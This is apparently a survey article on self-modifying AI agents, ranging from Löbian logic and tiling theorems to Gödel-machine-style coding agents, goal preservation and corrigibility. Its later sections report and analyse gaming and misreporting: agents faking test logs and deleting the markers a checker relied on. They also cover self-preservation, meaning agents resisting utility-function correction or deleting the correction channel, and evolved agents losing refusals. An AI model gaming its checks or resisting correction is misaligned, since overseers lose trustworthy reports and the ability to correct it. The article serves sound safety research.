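Trusting a successor too much can be worse than not trusting it enough. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same program.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will press it. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

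An agent whose theory contained line 3 could carry out this reasoning formally. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot justify waiting, so it takes its default action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the procrastination paradox. Any way round the obstacle has to allow safe delegation without allowing endless delay.

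The methods that use *κ* pass this test, and so does the rising series of theories. "The button gets pressed within *κ* steps" is false for an agent that waits when *κ* is 0, so the agent cannot prove it by deferring. The rising series does not cover statements such as "The button gets pressed at some time." If the task has a natural deadline, a builder can also count waiting past it as failure.

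Fallenstein and Soares extend the rising series to agents that collect rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose each step can earn at most 1 point, the first step counts in full, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Everything after the eleventh step is then worth less than a thousandth of a point in total. The agent can therefore compare two plans by checking finite stretches of time and adding a small allowance for the rest.

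### Probabilities in place of proof

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) sets out a related theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all its own arithmetical sentences. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system of probabilities can come very close to doing so. Their reflection principle requires that if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

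That small gap prevents a paradox. Let *S* be the sentence "the probability of *S* is below ½". If the system knew its exact probability for *S*, it could tell whether *S* was true. It would then have to assign *S* a probability of 1 if the value was below ½ and 0 otherwise, and either assignment would contradict that value. Under the reflection principle, *S* can have a probability of exactly ½. The system is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits around ½, but it is not certain which side of ½ the value is on.

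The result shows that such a system exists, but not how to compute one, and Demski and colleagues describe it as computationally infeasible. It also fails the test with the button, where, according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. This is good evidence that the trouble does not come from formal proof alone.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that a computer can run, at least in principle. The method works like a market. A share in a sentence eventually pays 1 if the sentence is provable, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. Every efficient trading program takes part, and the method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing some simple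 pattern, a trader could exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system comes to trust its own later prices. Roughly, its price for *P* today, on the condition that its price for *P* a year from now will be above 90%, is at least about 90%. It also becomes confident that *T* has no contradiction shorter than *n* symbols, even for an *n* far beyond any search it has had time for. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is approximate and never becomes a proof.

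These guarantees apply only in the long run, and nobody can generally say when they take effect. Demski and colleagues note that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it might approve a disastrous rewrite on its fifth day without violating any theorem. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, not how an agent should choose its actions.

### Newer tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions, so that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges each response by the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

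The theorem is easy to prove if the agent chooses its whole table of responses at once and the environment rewards only outward behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification then earns the same as a plan that behaves identically without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later self to trust.

An agent that chooses each response separately can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red with probability *q*, pressing red earns 5*q* dollars on average and pressing green earns 10(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is above two thirds, so the agent can end up pressing red both times. It would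 then gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

Their main theorem therefore assumes that no such coordination problem exists, and that each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications. The agent knows its later self's decision procedure but not the decisions it will produce. The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open. Forcing it is no better than the best possible pair of choices, and the agent expects its later self to choose its half of that pair without being forced.

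That expectation is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They present the theorems as sketches. They also point out that a learning agent cannot find out from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

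*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most *ε*, self-modification can look better by at most *ε*. The note argues that for a suitable learning agent, the average error tends towards zero. But the average can tend towards zero even if the agent makes a mistake on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and any one of those mistakes could be a rewrite that ends the learning.

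### Evidence in place of proof

The main objection to this line of work is that real systems rely on evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, and even on the assumption that its memory is reliable, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The heating controller's line 2 has this weakness, because full power protects the pipes only if the heater works. A controller that relied on tests would not need line 3 and could install its replacement after a successful trial week.

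Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it for reasoning about a successor's source code, where an agent may want very high confidence. They also expect similar problems in systems that do not use proofs. The procrastination paradox supports this expectation because it also arises with probabilities. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) supports it too, by showing that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

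Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the second agent only as an assistant that finds proofs, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A builder who trusts *T* could also program the controller to accept any replacement that keeps *T* and the proof checker unchanged. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the controller never has to prove that *T* is sound. This is probably enough for most practical purposes, but it covers only the kinds of successor the builder thought of.

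A general policy of trusting one's future reasoning still needs justification, even if each replacement is tested. A trial week is evidence about one replacement, but that replacement will choose the next one, using its own tests and its own interpretation of the results. Small error rates also add up. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of accepting a bad successor, the chance of accepting at least one in 100 generations is 63%. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million rewrites would require an error rate of about one in 100 million per rewrite. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 300 million independent trials without a failure. For properties that depend only on the code, a proof could show it with far less work.

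## Self-modification justified by tests

Most systems that rewrite themselves today make a change, run some tests, and keep the change if the results are good enough, without proving anything about it. A test needs no axioms about the world, but it can mislead, and passing one reveals little about the eventual result of a long series of changes.

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is the best-known reason to think such a series could go very far. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control.

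The argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but the total improvement could still be small, because each machine might beat the last by a smaller margin. An explosion also requires the designers' skill to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next design.

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three levels of self-modification. At the first, a program changes itself without necessarily getting better, like a virus that rewrites its code to avoid detection. At the second, it gets better by a fixed method, as the heating controller does when its nightly routine finds a better gain. At the third, the method of improvement also gets better, and only this level can produce the explosion that Good described.

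### How far the gains add up

Suppose the first rewrite adds *g* points of ability, and every later rewrite adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rewrites, the total gain is

*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), if *r* is not 1.

The central question about a self-improving system is how large *r* is. If *r* is below 1, the total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). With *g* = 10, that limit is 20 points for *r* = 0.5 and 100 points for *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1, every rewrite adds another 10 points. If *r* is 1.1, the 25th rewrite alone adds nearly 100.

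Two effects determine *r*. Gains grow if the improver, the program that writes the changes, gets better, and shrink as the easy improvements run out. Suppose each new improver is 1.2 times as good as the last, but the improvements still available are only 0.6 times as large. Then *r* is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and a first gain of 10 points leads to a total gain of about 36. If the improver never changes, *r* is 0.6 and the total is 25. Improving the improver therefore adds about 11 points, but the gains still shrink towards zero.

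Researchers can test whether an improver has improved by giving the old and new versions the same starting agent and budget, then comparing the resulting agents on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the changes. If the new version does better, this shows that the first factor is above 1, though *r* may not be.

### Prompts, memory, code and weights

An agent built on a language model can rewrite its prompts, its memory, its scaffold code or the model's weights. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves prompts, including the ones that tell a model how to revise other prompts. Agents that use the Reflexion method (2023) write notes about their failures and read them before trying again.

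Several systems edit their own scaffolds. In SICA (2025), the best-scoring agent so far edits the next version, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Most such systems make their changes between tasks, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, during a task.

Schmidhuber proposed a neural network that changes its own weights in 1993, and published a modern version with Kazuki Irie and colleagues in 2022. Its weights form a matrix *W*, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Given an input, *W* produces an answer and also two lists, *k* and *q*, and a number *β*. In simplified form, the network then replaces *W* with

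*W*′ = *W* + *β*(*Wq* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ.

If *β* is 1 and *k* has length 1, then *W*′*k* = *Wq*, so the new matrix gives the same output for *k* as the old one gave for *q*. The matrix determines its own changes because it produced *k*, *q* and *β*. The formula never changes, and ordinary training sets the starting weights.

SEAL (2025) changes a language model's weights less directly. The model writes its own training examples, and ordinary training on them updates its weights. Reinforcement learning then rewards the examples that led to a better model. The training algorithm and the reward stay fixed.

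Editing a scaffold is much cheaper than retraining a large model, and most of the recent experiments do only that.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The system works as follows:

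1. It starts an archive with a single agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files.
2. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best odds, but every agent has a chance.
3. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a feature. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
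4. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest candidates attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second experiment, on the Polyglot benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded those two ancestors.

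The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. This last change improves accuracy by using more computation, so the before and after scores compare agents that use different amounts of computation.

Picking the best of many agents also inflates its score. If 80 agents each had an independent 20% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically solve about 20, or 33%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvement was still real, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

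The researchers also ran two reduced versions. One kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, so a bad change made every later improvement harder. In the other, the original agent wrote all the changes. Its gains tapered off early, while the full system kept improving. This suggests the improver did get better, at least at programming. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so it is hard to repeat the comparison enough times to measure the effect well.

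The language model's weights, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Hyperagents* that the routine that turned test logs into instructions was also fixed. The design relies on self-editing being a programming task, so that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving themselves. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not make an agent better at editing itself.

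### Better ways to search

An agent with a high score does not always produce good descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks but its children solve only 5 of 20, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 12 of 20. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule favours A because it scored higher. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) instead pools the results of each agent and all its descendants. That gives A 11 of 30 and B 16 of 30, so B is more likely to be chosen as a parent.

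They checked this measure against completed searches, giving more weight to agents with more test results. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation with the best score among an agent's descendants was 0.29 for the Darwin machine's measure and 0.78 for the pooled measure. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.51, so the pooled measure's advantage was much smaller.

With 800 task attempts each, the Huxley machine scored 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The difference in computation was clearer, with the Huxley machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. The experiments do not show whether the improver got better at making changes, because descendants can score well by inheriting good code even if their ancestor was poor at making them.

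*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or show it how an agent from another branch handled the same task.

The Mendel machine raised a Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley machine raised it to 77.9%, each with 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. Without comparisons between branches, the Mendel machine still had one more kind of evidence than the Huxley machine but scored lower, at 74.6%. Differences of a few points between single runs may therefore be noise, but the 15-point gap between the full Mendel machine and the Huxley machine is less likely to be.

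Liu and colleagues did not test old improvers against new ones either. Researchers made the main change to the improvement method in both the Huxley and the Mendel machine, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the agents can improve that method themselves.

### Improvers that can change

A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents evolve on two kinds of task, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Some hyperagents added a record of which changes had helped. Others kept notes for later versions. For example, one wrote that a reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and that its reasoning should be combined with another reviewer's better balance.

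The researchers then tested the evolved improvers on the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver stayed fixed and had 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| Starting grader | Improver | Median accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 |
| Evolved on the other tasks | Original | 0.100 |
| Original | Evolved on the other tasks | 0.620 |
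| Evolved on the other tasks | Evolved on the other tasks | 0.630 |

This result on held-out tasks is the clearest evidence here that an improver improved, and swapping the two parts separately shows that the improver made the difference. The size of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original grader scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format. An improver could therefore gain a lot at once by fixing the format. The test also fixed the number of rounds but not the resources each round used.

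In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the systems that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640, and those from the original reached 0.610. With five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. An evolved improver clearly gave a head start, but it may not have raised the level the system eventually reached.

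Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled cost more strictly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, giving every version of their agent the same amount of money for a given task. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four held-out benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting.

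One of the most useful changes shortened the prompts. The original agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final one used a summary. On the held-out benchmarks, this made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, leaving more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

The hand-built agent did all the rewriting in that run, so the improver never changed, although Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement. They tested the closed loop separately, in what they call an ignition test. The version accepted at step 47 was the improver in three runs of 50 steps, and the hand-built agent was the improver in three others. All six runs started by rewriting version 47. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the hand-built agent. Runs with version 47 as the improver approached their final grade after about 20 steps, compared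 with about 40 for the hand-built agent, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

The ignition test is hard to pass because the hand-built agent was already a strong improver. Including the original agent as a third improver would have shown whether version 47 had become better at improving agents than the version it started from.

### Searching with few test scores or none

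Testing a change usually costs far more than writing it. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of one rewrite at $0.12 and of testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks at $6.00. Before testing a new agent, their system has a language model compare its code with that of up to ten earlier agents, at about $0.04 per comparison. It tests the most promising agents first and keeps writing new ones without waiting for the results. In four runs of 30 rewrites, the best agents scored between 32.0% and 35.6% on the full Polyglot benchmark, above the Darwin machine's 30.7% after 80 rewrites. The two systems used different language models to write the changes, so the comparison is not exact, and it does not test whether the improver got better.

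*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used no task scores during the search. Each agent reads records of how earlier agents edited themselves, including failed edits, and then edits its own code. One agent built a tool for reading these long records. An agent in a parallel line copied the tool's code, while the first agent used the tool to study and copy a search function from that line. Agents used the tool only for self-improvement and not on the programming tasks that followed.

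To test the improver directly, Yang and colleagues also ran a second set of searches in which the original agent made every edit. On 120 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, agents using GPT models scored 76.2% with an evolving improver and 74.6% with the original one. Agents using DeepSeek models scored 86.7% and 83.8%. These differences amount to about two and three and a half tasks, and each score is the average of two agents from a single search, so chance could explain them. The searches ran for the same number of generations but may not have cost the same.

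ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, separately writes seven changes to the same parent. A language model then reads the seven versions and combines the compatible changes into one successor. The system checks only that the successor runs properly. Removing those checks lowered the average score on three benchmarks to 52.0%, below the original agent's 62.7%.

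On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but they had used those tasks to guide their searches. They also took about 43 and 16 hours, while ELITE took about 5. The three systems ranked differently on held-out tasks.

| System | Scores that guided the search | Held-out test | Before | After | Source |
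|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | Zhang, Hu and colleagues |
| Darwin | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% | Zhang, Hu and colleagues |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks in SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 40.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Huxley | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Mendel | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% | Liu and colleagues |
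| Darwin | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 65.3% | *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* |
| ELITE | None | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 73.3% | *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* |

The experiments used different language models and sets of tasks, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. In the last three rows, the two systems guided by scores gained over 26 points on the tasks used in their search but almost nothing on the held-out tasks. Much of what they learned may have been specific to the search tasks.

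One ELITE run also allows a rough estimate of *r*. Its first accepted rewrite raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5.0 points. Fitting the model to those figures gives an *r* of about 0.19. Scores cannot exceed 100%, which makes later gains look smaller. Measuring gains in log-odds of success partly corrects for this and raises the estimate to about 0.26. The gains clearly shrank, but not smoothly, since two of the later rewrites lowered the score. The experiment did not compare the evolved improver with the original, so it does not show how much of *r* came from the improver and how much from the shortage of easy improvements.

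### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories run a slower loop that includes people. Their staff use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results to develop a new model, which then helps build the next one.

This loop is the subject of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly through AI assistance. METR had access to internal data, but the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers.

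Even a precise figure for one period would not be enough to calculate *r*. If better models first doubled the pace of progress, later ones might raise it to four and then eight times the old rate, which would be a sharp acceleration, or only to 2.2 and then 2.3 times, which would mean the speed-up was levelling off. Research may also get harder, and Srikanth and colleagues cite a long-standing trend of diminishing returns on research spending.

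A self-rewriting program is much easier to study than an AI laboratory that uses AI in its own research. Researchers can restart the program from the same agent, put the old improver back and give both versions the same budget. They cannot rerun a laboratory's year with the AI help removed, and its staff, computers and data also change during the year. But a laboratory can improve things that the scaffold-editing systems leave fixed, including the model's weights, the training method and the hardware, so it has more room to improve.

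The work that people still do also limits the pace. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project then takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so research runs about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI's share took no time, research would run five times as fast. Going beyond that would require people to work faster or to hand over some of the remaining 20%, which may include checking the AI's work.

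## Goals and outside control under self-modification

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine might act so quickly and irrevocably that its makers could not gather the facts they needed to intervene before it finished. They would then have to be sure from the start that its purpose was the one they wanted, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". If the machine can modify itself, they also have to ask whether it will keep that purpose.

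### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable agent will usually protect its utility function. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent judges possible futures by its present utility function.
2. If its utility function changed, it would act to satisfy the new one.
3. It can foresee this.
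4. A future usually scores better on a utility function if a capable agent is working to satisfy that function.

An agent that judges futures by its current utility function will usually rate a future in which that function has changed as worse, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve. Such an agent doesn't have to be programmed to protect its goal, because protecting the goal is a means to achieving it.

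Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might benefit from visibly adopting a taste for revenge, for instance, if this deterred others from attacking it.

Bill Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly raises its expected score, and under that rule it never changes its utility function. The rule hides a weakness, because the agent also leaves itself unchanged when the expected scores tie. An agent that saw no difference between a harmless rewrite and a disastrous one would therefore keep its utility function too.

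### Three kinds of agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed that rule and asked which agents still keep their goals. With each action in their model, the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. A policy specifies an action for each possible history.

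Suppose the heating controller has ten nights left to run. Its present utility function gives a night a score of 0.8 if the controller heats the house and 0.2 if the heater stays off. On the first night, the controller can also replace this function with one that gives every night a score of 1, whether or not the house is heated. The new function would give it no reason to heat the house, so suppose the heater would stay off for the other nine nights. The value of keeping or replacing the function depends on how the controller calculates it.

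| How the agent judges the future | Keep the function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| By its present function, assuming its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 | Either |
| By its present function, applied to what it will really do | 8 | 2.6 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent always has a reason to replace its utility function. In their model, each later step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is less than 1. A utility function that always gives 1 therefore yields a total of 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), the highest that any plan can reach. After the change, the agent might be indifferent to being switched off, or its only aim might be to survive so that it keeps receiving the maximum utility.

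The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it may damage itself by accident because the formula it uses to choose actions leaves out the effects of self-modification. This can happen even if its designer gives it an accurate model of those effects.

The realistic agent keeps its goal. Suppose every version so far has chosen as well as possible by the original utility function, and the current version considers a successor that would choose badly in some situation that might arise. Keeping the original policy would score higher, so an agent that chooses perfectly would reject that successor. The next version therefore also chooses well, and the same argument applies to each later version. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

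This supports Omohundro's argument but also shows how much it depends on its premises. The argument does not apply to a hedonistic agent, which does not judge the future by its present goal, or to an ignorant one, which does not account for how its behaviour will change. Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since it maximises the very measure they use for performance. They also assume that it knows what every modification would do.

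Their chess example shows a further limit. A program plays through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1. A realistic agent would not use the command, because its future self would then have no reason to win at chess. But the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess software so that a lost game is reported as a win. This would change the information the agent receives but not its utility function.

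### Resistance to correction

Keeping a goal is a drawback if the goal is wrong. Suppose the controller's programmers realise that its utility function ignores the cost of electricity and want to install a better one. The corrected controller would heat less and score 0.6 a night by the present function. Over ten nights, the correction would reduce the total from 8 to 6. If the controller could block the update and lose 0.5 by doing so, it would block it and score 7.5.

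Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist in this way. The same comparison of scores leads to this conclusion, but their theorem does not prove it, because in their model only the agent itself makes changes. Whether a real agent would resist also depends on whether it anticipates the correction and can prevent it.

One proposed remedy is to compensate the agent for the points it loses when it is corrected. If the controller received 2 extra points whenever its programmers corrected it, it would score 8 either way and have no reason to block the update. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues found that making an agent indifferent to correction is not enough, because such an agent has no reason to preserve the mechanism for correcting it. If keeping the update channel open lowered its score by 0.01 points, the controller would score higher by deleting the channel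 or building a successor without one.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways a rational agent could modify itself to remove the part that might have discovered a mistake. Some designs let an agent learn its utility function gradually from people, but a realistic agent would want to stop that learning, because any later change is a loss by its current function. Other designs make an agent occasionally try random actions, in case its model of the world is wrong. These actions usually lower its expected score, so it may remove the code that produces them.

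### Small errors and lost learning

Real agents do not choose perfectly, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021) that this can undo the guarantee. They considered four imperfections: choosing actions slightly worse than the best, having slightly wrong values, having an inaccurate model of the world, and discounting the future at the wrong rate. The harm from slightly worse choices can grow exponentially over time, while the harm from the other three does not grow.

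Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step and counts each later step 10% less than the one before, so a perfect future is worth 10 points. It sometimes takes an action worth up to 0.01 points less than the best one. If it cannot modify itself, it chooses afresh at every step, and its total loss from these errors, counted from any step, is at most 0.1 points.

If an agent that discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step can modify itself, it might install a rewrite that works well for 66 steps and earns nothing from then on. The agent might accept this because the loss, discounted to the time of the rewrite, is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01 points. When the failure begins, the loss counted from that step is the full 10 points, but the rewrite has already replaced the version of the agent that would have rejected such a loss.

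This is a worst case, and most small errors would not select a rewrite that causes a disaster later. But it shows why permanent changes need a stricter standard than ordinary actions. If a version with the original way of judging could undo the rewrite later, it would detect the growing loss and do so.

Even an agent that scores each change correctly can make itself worse at learning. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) analyses changes that raise an agent's present score by letting it use ever more flexible models. Suppose the controller may add a special rule for each night in its records. After 30 nights, 30 rules can reproduce every past temperature exactly. Each rule improves the score on those records, but the rules contain no information about night 31.

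The paper proves that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning from any source of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible its models can become. It recommends accepting only changes that improve results on fresh data by a clear margin and keep the model below that limit. The controller's special rules would fail the test on fresh data. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, since large neural networks often do well on new data even when they are flexible enough to memorise their whole training set.

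### Gamed tests and lost refusals

The Darwin Gödel Machine has produced the kind of tampering that the chess theorem does not rule out. Some of its agents wrote logs that falsely showed they had run a program's tests. The researchers then tasked the system with reducing such false reports, which a checking function detected using special markers that the agent's own code added to the logs. One agent removed the markers, so the checker found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score, although the problem remained.

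The system made many changes and selected those that scored well. Deleting the markers scored well, so the agent did not need a goal of deceiving anyone. EURISKO's rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries also spread because it scored well. The researchers discovered the deletion because the system keeps a record of every version and what it changed.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for losses that no test was measuring in agents that changed their models, memories, tools or ways of organising work, and found safety problems with all four kinds of change. After a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from its own past tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed and nobody had attacked it. A customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to high ratings, and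 began to offer refunds that customers had not requested.

The drop in refusals is large, but its cause is less certain. The stored lessons came from tasks the agent had carried out, so they may have worked like a long series of examples of compliance. A memory written by a person might have had the same effect. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as reference material restored some but not all of the refusals.

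Builders can respond by testing for safety as well as performance after every change, but this catches only the losses that someone thought to measure. They can also let the tests change. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves its evaluators alongside its agents, in controlled stages that keep the scores stable. A changing test is harder to game than a fixed one, but the standard of improvement may drift too.

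### Rules inside the program and checks outside it

In their paper on self-simulating programs, Zhang and colleagues claim that such a program can reach every possible text. They argue that if a safety rule is part of the program's source, some sequence of self-modifications will therefore remove it. An evaluator that vetoes the removal cannot guarantee the rule's survival, because the evaluator is part of the source too. In their view, only a boundary that the program cannot write to, such as hardware or an institution, could protect the rule unconditionally.

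This corollary has the same flaw as the theorem it comes from, since it shows only that some choice of modifying code would remove the rule. A program that copies both the rule and the copying code into every successor never loses the rule. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also shows that a system may not do everything it can, since it can install any utility function at any step but never installs a harmful one.

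A weaker version of the corollary is still important. A rule inside the program lasts only as long as every version preserves the code that protects it, so one mistaken approval can end the protection for good. A check outside the program does not depend on every approval being correct. If the heater has a mechanical switch that cuts the power at 30 °C, the heater cannot overheat the room, however badly the controller rewrites its software. The switch does not prevent frozen pipes or high bills, which it does not measure.

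Placing a check outside the program is also not enough to make it safe. The chess program's utility function was supposed to be out of reach, but a bug in the interface exposed it. An agent with access to email might persuade someone to change a setting that it cannot change itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent left the checking function alone, but the check still failed because it relied on markers that the agent could delete. An outside check therefore needs information from outside the program, such as a reading from a sensor on the heater's cable.

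Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the rules for self-evolving agents in the scaffold. That works only if the agent cannot edit the part of the scaffold that enforces the rules. Many self-modifying agents work by rewriting their scaffolds, so a builder would have to split the scaffold into an editable part and a locked one.

Their further argument that outside selection avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem is mistaken, because the theorem applies equally to a procedure that runs outside the system. An outside judge can predict the system's behaviour no better than an inside one, but it has the advantage that the system cannot rewrite it.

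For systems close to full self-modification, Zhang and colleagues recommend a human veto over changes and regular outside audits, with the controls kept physically and administratively separate. They call human oversight the only boundary currently available, although their corollary also lists hardware, and a locked memory chip would qualify. People are better than a chip at judging unforeseen changes, but they are slow. If an agent proposes a rewrite every ten minutes and each review takes an hour, six reviewers have to work without a break, or the agent has to wait.

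### Pacing recursive self-improvement

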